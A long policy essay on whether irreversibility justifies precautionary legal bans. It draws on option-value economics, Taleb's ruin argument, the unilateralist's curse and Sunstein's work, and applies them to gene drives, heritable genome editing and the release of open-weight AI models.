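# Irreversibility as a legal ground for precautionary bans: genome edits, gene drives, AI model weights and self-propagating agents

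## What counts as irreversible, and what a precautionary ban does

A precautionary ban is a law that forbids an act before anyone has proved it harmful, because waiting for proof could mean acting too late. Governments have passed or debated such bans for pollutants, genetic engineering and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). A common argument for them is that nobody could undo the damage. The strength of that argument depends on what "irreversible" means and what exactly cannot be reversed.

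A drug can be withdrawn more completely than a published computer file. The American company Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) from 1999 until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug because of heart attacks and strokes among patients. Over 80 million people had taken it by then, according to Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. Pharmacies then stopped dispensing it, and the exposure ended. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, a language model (an AI system that produces text), and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model and posted it again on GitHub and Hugging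 Face, two sites where developers share code and models. Microsoft had no means of deleting all of the copies other people had made.

### Meanings of "irreversible"

In *Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. His earlier working paper gives the examples of a man who plays tennis this afternoon and never gets the working hours back, and a government that delays an oil project for five years, so that people permanently lose the use of that oil during those years. A legal rule against irreversible losses in this sense would forbid both playing tennis and staying at the office. But if a change counts as irreversible only when people couldn't undo it even with unlimited time, energy and money, then in principle almost nothing qualifies. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, say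 that any useful definition must avoid both results.

Three meanings lie between these extremes, and people often confuse them. Scientists are not much more careful about the distinction than anyone else. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 scientific articles that used either concept in a substantive way and found that about three quarters gave no definition.

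In the strictest sense, a change is irreversible if it is physically impossible to undo. Death is irreversible in this sense, and so, as far as anyone can now tell, is the extinction of a species. Buhr and colleagues call this the "categorical" sense and contrast it with a "relative" sense, in which a change is permanent on the timescales people care about but might reverse over longer ones. For example, some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which is effectively permanent for a government even though it is short in geological time.

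The relative sense leads to a second meaning, where reversal is possible but prohibitively expensive. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, doubts that a clear line separates the reversible from the irreversible. People can sometimes restore even lost forests, at a price, so the practical questions are how high the price is and who would pay it. Pols and Romijn define irreversibility relative to a party. A change is irreversible for someone if its effects will probably last that party's lifetime or longer, if the party lacks and cannot get the means to undo them, and if the change destroys something the party has reason to think irreplaceable (or creates something with no equivalent). Their example is the 99-year land lease that Tanzania's government granted to foreign investors, which the country will outlive but a smallholder who farmed the land will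 not.

The spread of stray copies of WizardLM 2 is irreversible in this second sense. Deleting every copy is physically possible, but someone would have to find every disk that holds one, including disks that are offline.

The third meaning concerns compensation. A burned refrigerator is gone for good, but nobody thinks the loss special, because money buys another. When people call the extinction of a tiger species irreversible, they usually mean more than that it is permanent. Sunstein calls such a loss "incommensurable" because the thing lost was unique and people did not value it on the same scale as money. He adds that this does not make it infinitely valuable. Pols and Romijn distinguish compensation from substitution with an example borrowed from another writer, in which a piece of bread may compensate someone for the loss of a glass of water but cannot substitute for it. A rebuilt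 Eiffel Tower could do everything the old one did and still fail to compensate for its loss. In a later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if whatever people can do is not enough.

These meanings call for different kinds of evidence. Biologists can determine whether a species is extinct. Whether a forest costs too much to restore depends partly on how much effort is reasonable, and whether money can make up for a loss is entirely a question of values. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, instead distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks whether each only describes a change or also evaluates it. Legislators who use "irreversible" in a statute as if it were a purely physical term have often made a value judgement without noticing.

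A workable legal definition combines the first two senses and treats harm as irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would have a prohibitive cost or take a very long time. Whether anything could compensate for the harm then helps determine how grave it is.

### A permanent act and a permanent harm

An act can be irreversible without doing harm. An extracted wisdom tooth does not grow back, as Sunstein observes, but no one proposes special precautions against removing one. Education is also hard to reverse, and Pols and Romijn count it as a structural improvement. Copies of a language model from 2024 may remain on thousands of hard drives for decades without causing harm.

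Vioxx is the converse case, in which an easily reversible act, selling a drug, caused irreversible harm. Dawn's *More evidence of Vioxx heart risks* (2005) reported an estimate by David Graham, a drug-safety official at the US Food and Drug Administration, that the drug had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, many of them probably fatal. Withdrawing Vioxx prevented further cases but did not undo the harm to people already affected.

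A reversible act can be stopped when evidence of harm appears, even if the harm already done may be permanent. Moslemzadeh and colleagues searched the records of British general practitioners to see how early the danger of Vioxx was detectable. In one of their two methods, they took patients who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure and compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods. A clear signal appeared with two years of data, and Vioxx stayed on sale for more than five. Had someone run that analysis at the time, Merck or a regulator could have acted on it and spared a great many people. An equally good early warning is much less useful, though not useless, once a file has spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that hosting sites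 significantly hinder many casual misusers when they take a model down, though motivated ones can still find copies.

Legal and policy texts do not always distinguish irreversible acts from irreversible harms. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI addresses harm, telling them to consider, among several other factors, whether the damage from a risk would be difficult or impossible to reverse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) addresses the act, stating that developers can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. An argument for a ban needs a permanent act, a grave harm, and some reason to think that the act will lead to the harm. Sunstein draws a comparison with the preliminary injunction, a court order that freezes a situation until the judges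 can hear the case. To obtain one, a plaintiff must show that the threatened harm is both irreparable and serious.

### Precaution and prevention

Lawyers distinguish precaution from prevention by the state of the evidence. Prevention deals with dangers that scientists understand fairly well, and precaution with dangers on which the evidence is incomplete or disputed. A regulator who knows roughly how many people a pollutant kills at a given dose, for example, can set a preventive limit and debate whether it is worth its cost. OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* cites the economists Gollier and Treich, who describe prevention as managing a risk and precaution as managing the wait for better information. Withdrawing the drug Vioxx after a clinical trial had shown that it caused extra heart attacks was prevention, whereas restricting it in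 2000, on suspicion, would have been precaution. The European Commission concedes that the line is hard to draw in practice, since some scientific doubt always remains.

The precautionary principle turns this attitude into a rule. In its basic form, which the Rio Declaration of 1992 made famous, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of its appeal to a record of early warnings that officials disregarded until the damage was done. Stronger versions oblige governments to act, or require whoever wants to do the risky thing to show that it is safe. There is no agreed text, and one scholar has counted at least 19 definitions. Most versions, however, exclude imaginary risks and require someone to have examined the evidence scientifically before the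 principle is invoked.

### What the law can do short of a ban, and what a ban adds

The precautionary principle, at least in its weaker forms, does not require a ban. According to the OECD's account of European practice, responses can range from launching a research project to recommending extra controls to adopting binding law, and sometimes the right response is to do nothing.

The mildest legal response is disclosure. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve, but leaves them free to go ahead. Disclosure can also come after the event, when it may help later victims but cannot stop the original act. The law firm BCLP reports that the EU's AI rules give a developer two days to tell the authorities if its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of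 critical infrastructure.

A legislature can also shift the burden of proof, so that the maker must prove a product safe rather than an agency having to prove it dangerous. This procedural change often decides the outcome, because the party with the burden loses whenever the evidence is inconclusive. A product whose safety is in doubt then stays off the market instead of remaining on sale.

Conditional permission usually builds on such a shift. The act is unlawful by default, but an applicant who passes stated tests may go ahead, often on a small scale first. Most countries license medicines this way. Moslemzadeh and colleagues estimate that companies or regulators eventually withdraw about 4% of newly introduced drugs because of serious effects that the trials before approval had missed. That error rate is tolerable partly because somebody can stop the sales. If regulators applied the same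 tests, with the same error rate, to acts that nobody can reverse, every mistake would be permanent. Much of the disagreement over irreversible technologies is about whether the tests should therefore be stricter or whether testing before the act cannot be enough.

A moratorium forbids the act for everyone until a set date or until a condition is met, such as scientists answering a particular safety question. Conditional permission lets individual applicants proceed if they make a good enough case, but a moratorium does not. A permanent ban has no built-in end, though a legislature can repeal it. Either kind of ban is precautionary if lawmakers impose it before there is proof of harm. Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969 already let authorities prohibit an activity if its risk of harm was not too remote, without having to show that harm would occur.

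Unlike the milder measures, a ban therefore penalises the act itself, whether or not anyone has been harmed, and removes the case-by-case judgement in which a regulator might be wrong. A mistaken ban is also safer than a mistaken release in one respect, because a parliament can repeal a statute but nobody can recall a released organism. Repeal does not, however, give back the years in which patients or researchers went without the technology, as in Sunstein's oil example. The OECD also reports a criticism that the European Commission's 2000 guidance on precaution assumed authorities could easily reverse such decisions when new findings came in, and ignored the stigma that can attach to a technology.

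### Four technologies, three views

Four technologies raise the problem in a sharp form, two of them biological and two digital.

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm that doctors then use to start a pregnancy, so that descendants can inherit the change. Editing a sick adult's blood cells is not heritable, because the patient does not pass those cells on to children.

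A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

Open-weight release means publishing a trained AI model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Weights are the numerical parameters that define how a model behaves, and they "capture what the model has learned" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have released models this way. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests.

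A self-propagating agent is an AI system that can copy itself to other computers and keep running without its operator's help. "Agent" here means a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own, rather than only answering questions as a simple chatbot does.

There are three competing views on how the law should treat irreversible acts. On the prohibition view, the law should forbid such an act once credible evidence points to grave harm, without waiting for proof. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) takes this view on publishing the weights of the most capable AI systems. Supporters of permission in stages would let such acts proceed step by step, with each step depending on the test results so far. *Beyond the Binary* proposes roughly this approach for open-weight models. Those who weigh losses on both sides treat irreversibility as one consideration among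 several, because a ban also causes permanent losses and because, as Sunstein wrote in a Cato Institute essay, trying to take precautions against everything would forbid "every imaginable step, including no step at all".

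## The case for banning what cannot be undone

Supporters of prohibition make four arguments, drawn from environmental economics, probability theory, the study of group decisions, and ethics. A person can accept one and reject the rest, and each would justify a somewhat different law.

### Keeping the option open

The economic argument dates from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to keep an old redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. If the authorities wait a year, they can still allow logging, but once the old forest is cut, they cannot get it back. If they don't yet know what the forest is worth, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of timber with recreation leaves out. Economists call this option value, the value of keeping a choice open while learning more.

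Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result while studying a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners often compare options by replacing each uncertain future benefit with its average. Henry proved that this method leads them to choose the irreversible option too often, even if they care only about average results and not about risk.

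Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning in a model with two periods. Imagine two planners who both leave a piece of land undeveloped for now. One of them settles today, on the basis of averages, what will happen to it in the second period. The other waits for the uncertainty to clear and then picks whichever use has turned out better. The planner who waits can never do worse on average, because

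E[max(preserve, develop)] ≥ max(E[preserve], E[develop])

where E means the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The gap between the two sides is the option value.

Irreversibility can make waiting the better choice even when releasing something now has a positive expected value. Suppose that releasing an organism or a file yields 10 per period for two periods if it is harmless, which has a probability of 0.9. With probability 0.1 it is harmful and causes a total loss of 100, and nobody can take it back. Releasing it now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 on average, which is better than doing nothing, so release would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if one period of research would reveal whether it is harmful, waiting and then releasing it only if it is safe yields 10 with probability 0.9 and avoids the loss. Waiting is therefore worth 9 on average,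 1 more than releasing now.

If the owner could instead withdraw the release after the first period, the loss would fall to 50. Acting now would then be worth 18 − 5 = 13, and waiting would be a mistake. Acting now is also better if the release is permanent but the research produces no useful information. Releasing in the second period would then be worth 9 − 10 = −1, so anyone who waited would never release, while acting now would be worth 8.

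| Situation | Acting now | Waiting one period |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent release, waiting reveals the truth | 8 | 9 |
| Release can be withdrawn after one period | 13 | 9 |
| Permanent release, waiting teaches nothing | 8 | 0 (never release) |

Option value therefore supports delay only where the decision maker learns by waiting, as Fisher states. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay gains nothing if nobody can obtain the missing knowledge.

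Even in the favourable case, waiting is only slightly better, because it gives up an expected 9 in first-period benefits to avoid an expected loss of 10. If the chance of harm were 5% instead of 10%, releasing now would be worth 14 and waiting only 9.5. Waiting also depends on accurate research. With the chance of harm still at 10%, if the research cleared every harmless release but also missed two in ten harmful ones, waiting would be worth 7, and releasing now would again be better.

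Advocates can also overstate the value of learning. In the example, research is worth 9 to someone who has already decided to hold off, because without it they would never release anything. To someone who could release today for an expected 8, the chance to wait adds only 1. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the first quantity, the value of learning given that you preserve, from the second, the net value of preserving, which is the one a legislator needs when deciding whether to impose a delay.

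Few people have measured option value. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the 158 respondents valued the chance to wait a year and learn more at over 75% of what they would pay, on average, for the improvements. Here the value of waiting was a reason to delay protecting the environment, because the clean-up was what respondents would be committing to.

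The theory is also best supported for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to publish a file. Economists have found exceptions when a decision maker can choose how much to invest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than most of them recognise, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

A law based on option value would be a moratorium and would require research while it lasted. Applegate (2002) makes a related point about precaution in general in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*. A regulator who acts on uncertain evidence acts tentatively, which implies that someone will keep working to reduce the uncertainty. A moratorium that also banned the relevant experiments would remove its own justification. But some questions, such as how a modified insect fares in the wild, may be impossible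 to answer fully until someone releases it.

### Losses from which nobody recovers

If waiting would provide no new information, the example favours release, but only because the possible loss is 100. If the possible loss were 1,000, releasing now would be worth −82, and never releasing would be better. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) go further in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, arguing that some losses should not be assigned any finite value.

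Taleb and colleagues use the model of a gambler who loses everything and cannot return to the table. Probability theorists call this outcome ruin. A small chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but people who accept it once have the same reason to accept it again. If someone takes a 1% risk of ruin 100 times, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of ruin is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, although each decision looked reasonable by itself. After 500 such risks, it is above 99%. With a smaller risk, ruin takes longer to become likely. At one in ten thousand, the figure Taleb and colleagues use, the chance of ruin reaches 63% after ten thousand exposures.

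Taleb and colleagues conclude that weighting outcomes by their probability and averaging them fails when a loss could be total and permanent. They measure harm by adding up destruction over all the time it lasts, so a total loss that lasts forever is infinite. Multiplying an infinite loss by any probability above zero still gives an infinite loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. Experience doesn't help either, because a society cannot learn from its own extinction the way regulators learn from a drug that injures some patients, and the fact that extinction hasn't happened yet is little evidence about whether it will. They also treat scepticism about scientific models as a reason for caution, because the less anyone trusts a forecast, the wider the range of possible outcomes, including the very worst.

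Taleb and colleagues reserve the argument for the very few cases in which harm spreads through a whole system and could end in something like the extinction of humanity or of all life. The risks must also have "fat tails", which means that one extreme event can outweigh all the others put together. Wealth has fat tails, because one billionaire can have more of it than millions of other people combined. They leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because engineers have studied its dangers extensively and an accident stays local. They also class the damage from the painkiller Vioxx as local, and warn that a recall would come too late to stop a systemic harm.

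The arithmetic depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If people learn from each exposure and halve the risk every time, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 2%, however long they continue. The appeal to infinity is weaker still. If any chance of infinite loss rules out an act, it also rules out a ban that has some tiny chance of blocking a technology humanity will need to survive. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are small enough to count as zero, since the earth has come through trillions of natural variations. That is sensible, but somebody must then judge which probabilities are small enough, and the argument from infinity was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

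"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)", a 2014 paper by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, calls for severe limits on genetically modified organisms (GMOs). Modified crops can breed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two. In 2014, modified varieties made up almost 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans grown in the United States, so an undetected error could reach almost everyone.

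The main objection is that GMOs are not a ruin problem. Farmers have altered the genes of crops by selective breeding for many generations, and defenders of GMOs regard laboratory methods as more of the same. Taleb and colleagues answer that traditional breeding is slow and local, so a bad variety dies out where it arose, whereas a seed company can put an engineered one into fields across a continent within a few years. Their point about speed and uniformity is fair, but both are features of modern agriculture rather than of genetic engineering. The paper illustrates the danger of uniform crops with the potato famine of the nineteenth century. That famine was terrible, but it involved no engineered potatoes and did not threaten the human species.

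The disagreement is about whether a ban requires a plausible route from the act to the catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues say it does not, because scientists can establish that a harm would spread through a connected system without knowing what the harm would be. Critics can accept that modified genes spread and still ask why the result would be ruin rather than a serious but bounded loss. Without an answer, evidence that something spreads would have to count as evidence that it causes ruin, even though many harmless things spread.

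### When the most optimistic actor decides

Both arguments so far treat society as a single decision maker. But many laboratories, companies or governments may be able to take the same permanent step, and one of them acting is enough to make it happen. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that such a group will act too often even if every member wants only the common good.

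One of their historical cases is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many landowners could have introduced wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, and almost none did. But in 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland despite the other landowners' restraint.

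In the model, an initiative has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each of N actors forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is smaller than x. If V is negative, the chance that at least one actor wrongly goes ahead is

1 − F(−V)^N

If a harmful initiative has a true value of −1, and actors' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four actors, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty. Nobody in the model is reckless or selfish, and the errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. But the initiative goes ahead if the highest estimate is positive, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Winning bidders at auctions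 often overpay for the same reason.

Other actors can undo a mistaken initiative if it is reversible, although they waste effort and may end up in a tug-of-war with whoever started it. They cannot correct even the first mistake if the step is permanent. Bostrom and colleagues count gene drives among the cases where the problem could arise, both when someone releases an organism and when someone publishes the instructions for making one.

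The size of the effect depends on whether the actors err independently. Real experts read the same journals and often share blind spots. If all four relied on one flawed study, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistake would fall back to 16%. In most fields the chance is presumably between 16% and 50%, which is still a good deal worse than with one careful decision.

Bostrom and colleagues want each actor to become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias, rather than a general ban. One way is to require a higher estimated value before going ahead. If the true values of initiatives vary around zero as widely as the errors do, an actor who shares the power to act with one other should go ahead only when the estimate exceeds 0.54, and one of four actors only when it exceeds 1. Another way is to follow a law or a majority vote. American microbiologists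 did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

A legal prohibition is a natural extension of this, since it does not rely on the self-restraint of the most optimistic person in the field. The model gives less support to a prohibition that any single objector can keep in place, because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, the curse also works in reverse. When every member of a group has a veto, as the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council do, the most pessimistic member decides the outcome, and the group blocks too many good initiatives. The argument therefore favours collective decisions over solitary ones, whether the decision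 is to proceed or to block. A national law is also only a partial remedy, because the decision then passes to whichever country judges the initiative most favourably.

Some of history's most admired acts were unilateral. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most colleagues with access to them would probably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone dissenters who were right better than those who did damage. They add that deference to authority may once have discouraged unilateral action so strongly that the unilateralist's curse partly corrected for it. They suspect this deference has weakened in modern science, where prizes go to whoever is first.

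### People who cannot consent

Even a unanimous vote among the people able to act would leave out almost everyone who has to live with the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors, two of whom favour an initiative that will affect millions of others, nearly all of whom think it harmful. They suggest it might be morally better to count the millions' views too, but leave the question open. A permanent change may also affect people not yet born, who can't be consulted.

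Imposing a risk on strangers is worse when the result is permanent. The next generation never agreed to a noisy airport that a government builds today, but they can close it. If someone alters a wild species for good, later generations can neither refuse the change in advance nor undo it once they know what it is like. Taleb and colleagues attribute a commercial version of this complaint to a rational consumer, who does not want to bear, or have descendants bear, the consequences of errors by Monsanto's executives.

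The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld, whom Applegate quotes, puts the argument in more practical terms. Regulators who decide under scientific uncertainty will sometimes be wrong. Their mistakes will hurt either the victims of a harmful activity they permitted or the people who hoped to profit from a harmless one they banned. Geistfeld understands precaution as the choice to put the burden of error on those who directly benefit from the activity instead of on people it might injure. This turns the question of consent into one of fairness, which can be answered without consulting people who are not yet born.

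The argument from consent is a weaker ground for prohibition than it looks. Future people cannot consent to a ban either, and those who would have benefited from the technology may have as much reason to complain. Requiring actual consent would also forbid almost everything, since nearly every road and city shapes the lives of people who had no say in it. The remaining question is what future people could reasonably be expected to accept, and reasonable people routinely accept small risks for large benefits. Geistfeld himself would keep cost-benefit analysis but apply it with the values that potential victims would reasonably choose. The argument from consent is therefore more useful for deciding who should have to prove safety than for justifying a permanent ban.

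### Sunstein's principle and its limits

Sunstein turns the first of these arguments into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When officials face a possible irreversible loss and do not know how likely or large it is, or when it would come, they should be willing to accept a burden, such as an expense or a strict regulation, to keep the ability to prevent it. Sunstein calls this approach "act, then learn", where acting means taking precautions. As an example, he uses the American judge Richard Posner's argument that moderate cuts in emissions now may preserve the option of stopping global warming later at a lower cost, whereas greenhouse gases already in the air are practically impossible to remove.

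Preserving an option is worthwhile only if it doesn't require giving up too much, and a total ban usually requires giving up more than any other way of preserving it. Sunstein offers no formula for how much to give up, but says that it depends on the size and likelihood of the losses. Most of his limits on the principle are reasons why a precaution may require giving up too much.

Permanence alone does not justify a ban, since extracting a wisdom tooth is also permanent. Irreversibility makes a serious harm worse, but a trivial harm is still trivial when it cannot be undone.

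Another problem is that both regulating and not regulating may cause irreversible losses. A country that burns less coal may build more nuclear reactors, which carry permanent risks, and companies cannot recover the money they spend on pollution controls. American courts faced this problem when environmental groups asked them to halt logging projects. For a time, some courts presumed that environmental damage was irreparable and readily granted such requests. They made an exception where a halt would itself do irreparable harm, for example by preventing the removal of diseased trees and letting the infection spread through national forests. Sunstein thinks Posner overlooked the sunk costs of cutting emissions, although he agrees that the damage from climate change is grave enough to justify them.

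Future generations will also probably be richer and know more, which complicates any appeal to their interests. The economist Thomas Schelling saw no sense in making a relatively poor present generation pay for the problems of a wealthier future one. Sunstein accepts that this strengthens the case for waiting, but replies that delay can also reduce what later generations can do. Their wealth will not help them much if the species they would have paid to save is already extinct. A ban that keeps future options open may also fall hardest on the poorest people alive today, because the benefits of genetic engineering are likely to be greatest in poor countries.

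The last of Sunstein's qualifications favours stricter bans. People sometimes want less flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A legislature that expects pressure from lobbyists, or distrusts its own patience, might prefer a firm prohibition to one it can easily relax. Option value cannot justify this preference, because the purpose of an option is to leave the decision open. Sunstein grants that such a commitment can be very valuable, but warns that it may create problems of its own. A ban designed to withstand lobbying would also be hard to relax if new evidence showed that the act was safe.

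## The cases for permission in stages and for weighing losses on both sides

Two groups of critics accept that some acts cannot be undone but still reject a categorical ban on them. One group wants permission granted in stages, with each act tested first, and the other wants the losses from refusing permission weighed against the losses from granting it.

### Testing before release

Permission in stages, the usual rule for medicines, is harder to apply to AI models because nobody can undo the last stage, publishing the weights. *Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes more stages before that point. Most models could still be published. A model that exceeds a danger threshold but is valuable to science would go only to researchers with verified credentials, as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other people could test it in a sandbox,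 a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Under the proposal, a model that can't be released safely "must not be released at all," so some models might stay closed for good.

A developer can shut down a sandbox at any time. Downloads for vetted researchers are less reversible, since each copy could leak. The early stages are also useful only if they show what would happen after full publication. They may not, because, as *Beyond the Binary* itself notes, even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), and standard tests often miss the change. Evaluators can partly address this problem by removing the safeguards themselves and measuring what the resulting model can do, but they cannot test every tool that someone might later combine with it.

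Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed, also supports compulsory testing. In July 2026 American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, shortly after one of them, Kimi K3, had come close to the best American systems. Amodei wrote on the company's site that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights as a category, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests before release, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. He accepts that nobody can withdraw published weights, which he considers a reason to test first and find out whether a particular open model adds danger and whether anyone can reduce it.

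Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, would make it much harder for a government to stop a release. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) says he once wanted something like the FDA, the US agency that approves medicines, for software. He gave this up because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. He now prefers to regulate AI as governments regulate driving, with separate duties for carmakers, drivers and the bars that serve them alcohol. A model's developer would answer for testing and for the decision to release, a company that builds a product on the model would answer for the data and tools the product can reach, and users would answer for deliberate misuse.

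Blocking publication would be an exceptional step. Before taking it, a government would need clear evidence that the answer to two questions is yes:

- Would releasing the model make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools people already have?
- Would blocking the release meaningfully reduce that danger, rather than shift access to another country or another distributor?

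Buytaert uses "catastrophic" to mean mass casualties or something comparable, not ordinary fraud or faulty products. He describes himself as a firm supporter of open weights, but concedes that a release could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open model had crossed his threshold, but he thought one eventually would.

### Who has to prove what

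The three proposals differ most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose evaluators find that a model helps a beginner with several steps in making a dangerous virus, but cannot tell whether the beginner could complete it. Under *Beyond the Binary*, the weights stay unpublished because the developer must show that the risks are under control and has not done so, though vetted researchers might still get access. Under Buytaert's test, the developer may publish because the government must justify a restriction and has not done so. Amodei's post would require the developer to submit to the tests but presumes in favor of neither side, so the outcome would depend on the pass mark, which the post does not specify.

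Supporters of prohibition can object that Buytaert's evidence will usually arrive too late, since the clearest evidence that something makes catastrophes easier is a catastrophe. *Beyond the Binary* similarly argues that without systematic testing, people may learn only after a model's release that it was dangerous. Mandatory tests of the kind Amodei wants would meet much of this objection, because they could provide evidence on Buytaert's first question while the weights are still private. They cannot settle his second question, which depends on what other developers and other countries do. A government could prove that a model was extremely dangerous and still fail to meet Buytaert's standard because a foreign company was about to publish an equivalent.

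The burden of proof in *Beyond the Binary* has the opposite weakness, because a developer cannot prove that no one will ever use a model's published weights to cause serious harm. If a regulator required such proof, permission in stages would amount to a ban on publishing any highly capable model. *Beyond the Binary* asks only for credible evidence that developers can effectively mitigate the risks, but it accepts that some models may never qualify and that most of the world would then go without them.

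### Harm from refusing

On the second view, permanence creates no presumption. Sunstein (2003) gives the general argument in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He criticizes the strong version of the principle, which requires strict rules for anything that might endanger people or nature, however weak the evidence and however high the cost. He objects that it gives no guidance, rather than that it is too strict. The regulation it seems to require also creates possible risks, which the principle forbids too.

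Long trials protect patients from bad drugs but keep good drugs from patients who need them. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban most products containing asbestos, but many of the likely substitutes also cause cancer. The agency's head later worried that the cost of meeting strict limits on arsenic in tap water might close local water companies and leave people to dig private wells, whose water could contain even more arsenic.

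Even the expense of regulation may cause deaths, since poorer people tend to die younger. Sunstein cites an estimate of one death for every $7.25 million a regulation costs, though he does not vouch for the figure. At that rate, a $200 million rule might cause almost 30 deaths, and anyone who must guard against every possible harm has to count this one too.

Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why so many people find the strong principle's advice clear even if it forbids everything. People dislike losing what they have more than they dislike missing a gain, and they notice dangers that come easily to mind. They therefore notice a patient injured by a new drug but overlook one who died waiting for it. Sunstein does not object to the weak version of the principle. He would match the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence might justify research, somewhat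 stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence legal controls.

Defenders of precaution reply that the risks on the two sides of a choice are often unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* gives the example of saving energy, which carries no appreciable risk, instead of drilling for oil at sea, which risks catastrophic and irreversible damage. This is a good answer where such a harmless alternative exists, but regulators have to examine the risks on both sides, as Sunstein recommends, to find out whether one does.

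A better defence is to confine the principle to harm that is both grave and irreversible. Most of the costs of regulation then no longer count, because companies can usually earn back lost money. This removes much of the paralysis but not all of it, because a patient's death is equally irreversible whether a drug or a delay in providing it was the cause.

### Whether the benefit can wait

Supporters of a ban have a more practical argument for treating a mistaken ban differently from a mistaken release. Nobody can recall a release, but a parliament can lift a moratorium, and people can often still get the benefits it delayed.

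The value of waiting depends heavily on whether people can later recover the benefit they miss during the wait. In the earlier numerical example of a permanent release, waiting for conclusive research was worth 9 and releasing at once was worth 8. The gap was small because the first period's benefit was lost for good. If people could still collect the full 20 after the wait, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 20 = 18.

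A ban can delay some benefits without destroying them. Oil left in the ground for five years can still be sold. But a treatment delayed by five years cannot help a patient who died in the fourth, and a gene drive against malaria cannot help people who died of the disease while regulators considered it. In such cases the delay itself causes permanent harm, so the ban's supporters can no longer rely on the asymmetry between reversible delay and irreversible harm. They have to compare the number and likelihood of deaths with and without the ban.

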